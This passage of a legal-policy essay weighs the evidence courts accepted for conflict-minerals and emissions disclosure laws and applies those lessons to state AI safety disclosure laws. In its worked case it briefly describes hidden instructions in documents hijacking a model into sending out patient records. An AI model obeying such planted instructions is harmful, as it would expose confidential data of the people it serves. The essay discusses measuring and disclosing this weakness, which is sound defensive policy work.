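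The studies also provide almost no evidence about the effect of the phrase that the court struck down. The SEC suspended the requirement to use it before the first reports were due, so companies publishing it cannot have caused the violence after 2014. If the disclosure regime did harm, most of that harm came from the duties to investigate and report, which the ruling left in force.

The SEC would have had a better case if it had claimed only Judge Srinivasan's narrower aim, cutting the money armed groups made from minerals. Kavanagh reports in *US conflict minerals law not reducing war in Congo, GAO says* that experts told GAO they would not expect disclosure alone to reduce violence much in such a complex conflict. The narrower aim has some support, since United Nations investigators reported that armed groups had fewer chances to profit from tin, tantalum and tungsten as tracing spread,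 although they continued to profit from gold.

An interest in informing investors and customers would have been even easier to support, since experts and industry representatives told GAO that the rule had improved companies' reporting. But even that evidence is mixed, because an estimated 62 percent of the companies that carried out due diligence for their 2023 reports still could not determine where their minerals came from.

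### The emissions studies that helped California

California had much better evidence for its emissions law. The Central District of California described four studies of how companies' emissions change after disclosure, three of which concerned mandatory reporting. WilmerHale reports that the Ninth Circuit credited studies showing reductions of about 7 to 8 percent.

One of the three studies examined a British rule that has required listed companies to report their emissions since 2013. It appears to be *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, by Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021). The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change at British companies after the rule with the change at other European companies over the same period. For example, if British companies' emissions fell by 11 percent and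 the others' fell by 3 percent, the estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of 8 percentage points, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of about 8 percent. They found no significant change in the companies' gross margins, which helps a state answer the objection that reporting is too burdensome.

The size of the effect is less certain than the court's figure suggests. In an earlier version of the paper, Downar and colleagues put it at 14 to 18 percent. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated about 16 percent for the same British law. But the effect is in the same direction in all these estimates, and a state under intermediate scrutiny does not have to prove an exact figure.

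The other two mandatory-reporting studies examined a federal program that requires large industrial sites to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, and found reductions of 7 and 7.9 percent. The higher figure matches the one in Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023), which found that sites used the published data to compare themselves with their peers. Concern about future legislation seems to have motivated the sites.

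Tomar also found that measuring emissions without disclosing them did not seem to reduce them. This helps a state defend a public reporting requirement, because a company may argue that it could instead keep records and show them to inspectors. If companies improve by comparing themselves with rivals, they need to see their rivals' figures.

Researchers may soon have less of this data. According to EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026), the EPA administrator announced in September 2025 that the agency would seek to end the federal program.

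The fourth study in the Central District of California order covered companies that disclosed voluntarily. Their own emissions fell by 7 to 10 percent within three years, and their Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and customers, fell by 2 percent. This was some evidence on Scope 3, but it did not help California in the Ninth Circuit. A challenger could cite the study to argue that the state did not need to compel disclosure, since these companies had volunteered.

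None of this research tested California's own law, which also covers private companies. Many large companies already report voluntarily, so a new duty will probably change their behavior less. The evidence was still good enough because the research measured the result California wanted, in companies with similar duties.

### One law, several purposes

In his 2025 order, Judge Wright examined California's evidence separately for each purpose of SB 253. The Ninth Circuit later agreed with him about investors and emissions, except for Scope 3, and about misleading speech.

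| Purpose | California's main evidence | Judge Wright's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Informing consumers | Companies advertised green products, and studies in Germany and China examined what shoppers would buy | Not enough, because a company's total emissions do not tell a shopper about one product |
| Informing investors | CalPERS, the state employees' pension fund, used emissions figures, and studies linked high emissions to financial risk | Enough |
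| Reducing emissions | The four studies of disclosure | Enough |
| Correcting misleading speech | An expert found at least one sign of "greenwashing" at 96 percent of companies with emissions targets | Not enough, because several of the signs, such as lobbying against climate laws, did not show that anyone had been misled |

Although large, the 96 percent figure did not help because it measured the wrong thing. The evidence about consumers had the same problem. It might have supported a carbon label on each product, but not a company-wide total.

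The choice of purpose also explains much of the difference from the conflict-minerals case. The Chamber of Commerce argued that California had not shown that the law would have a material effect on climate change. But the courts accepted reducing emissions as the purpose, which a company can do by burning less fuel. If they had treated stopping climate change as the purpose, the state would probably have lost, because an 8 percent cut by some 2,000 companies would hardly alter the world's temperature. In the conflict-minerals case, the SEC had described its purpose as easing a humanitarian crisis, and success depended on buyers, smelters, smugglers and armed groups.

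### What evidence would support AI safety disclosures?

A state defending an AI law would need different evidence for each of these purposes. If the purpose is to inform buyers, the state could show that customers use safety information and cannot get it in a form that lets them compare developers. xAI's praise of its own model cards and the California legislature's finding that voluntary reports were uneven already provide some support. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, can help show such gaps. But a higher score means only that buyers have more to read, and it cannot show that anyone is safer.

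If the state's purpose is to **inform investors**, it could call a pension fund as a witness, as California did. A stolen model or a serious accident could drive away a developer's customers and bring lawsuits, so investors have a financial reason to want incident reports and security test results. They have less reason to want a long account of the developer's safety philosophy. The state would also have to show that investors use the information, since a risk that looks important to a legislator may have little effect on what investors pay for shares.

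**Preventing harm** is the most natural purpose of a safety law, but it is also the hardest effect to prove. California's yearly totals of critical safety incidents could help show that the danger is real, but not that reporting prevents incidents. A rising total might mean only that developers had become better at noticing them. A case in which one developer's report led others to fix the same weakness would be stronger evidence, though anecdotal.

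A comparison like the British one would be difficult. SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of companies, too few for reliable statistics. The smaller developers that might serve as a control group differ from them in many other ways. Catastrophes are also so rare that several years without one would not prove that the disclosures work. Researchers could instead measure things that change more often, such as how quickly developers fix reported weaknesses or how often they delay a release after a failed test.

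The state should also collect evidence of how much more each developer spends on disclosure than it did on its earlier voluntary reporting. A smaller developer that had published nothing would therefore have the strongest claim that the law is burdensome.

Challengers could cite the Congo studies to warn of side effects. Armed groups moved to gold, which was harder to trace. Developers might likewise respond to a disclosure duty by running fewer tests or keeping more models in-house, where SB 53 does not require a public report. The Congo research does not show that they would, but a state that had looked for such effects would be better prepared than the SEC was.

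### A worked case: hidden instructions

Suppose a state requires developers to publish how often, in a named test, a model obeyed hostile instructions hidden in documents. A hospital that lets a model read its email would care about the result, because an attacker could use such instructions to make the model send out patient records. The state could defend the law in three ways.

1. **It prevents catastrophic cyberattacks.** The state would have to show that publication leads developers to strengthen their models, that stronger models defeat attackers, and that some of those attacks would have caused a catastrophe. It might find evidence for the first step, but the last would be mostly guesswork. A court that followed the 2015 majority would call this speculation.
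2. **It makes models harder to hijack.** This is something the state can measure. Suppose that after the law takes effect, the rate of successful attacks falls from 20 to 12 in 100 for developers that must publish, and from 20 to 16 in 100 for those that need not. The law might then deserve credit for 4 of the 8 points. With so few developers, chance could also explain the difference, but the state would at least have evidence of the right kind.
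3. **It helps organizations choose a model for confidential work.** The state could call a few hospital security officers to testify that they need the figure, and show that developers currently report results from different tests. The law achieves this purpose as soon as buyers can compare the published results, whether or not developers improve their models.

The state should probably rely on the third purpose and offer the second as support. Because it can assert more than one purpose, losing on one, as California did in the climate case, need not defeat its defense.

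A narrow purpose has a drawback, though. If the state says it only wants people to see the figure, publication will always achieve that, but a judge will say the law merely satisfies curiosity. The state therefore needs to connect the figure to a decision that matters, such as whether to trust a model with patient records. The disclosure must also fit that decision. An average for all of a developer's models would have the same defect as the company-wide emissions totals did for shoppers, so the law should require a result for each model.

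The narrow purpose of helping hospitals compare software would also be much less useful under strict scrutiny, where the state needs a compelling interest. That purpose probably isn't compelling, though preventing mass deaths clearly is.

The hospital's needs also cannot justify every safety disclosure. A hospital has little use for a test of whether a model can help someone make nerve gas, because its staff will not ask the model for that help. The state would have to defend disclosure of that result mainly on public safety grounds. Its most realistic evidence would be that developers strengthened their safeguards after seeing one another's results, much as Tomar found that industrial sites cut their emissions after comparing themselves with their peers.
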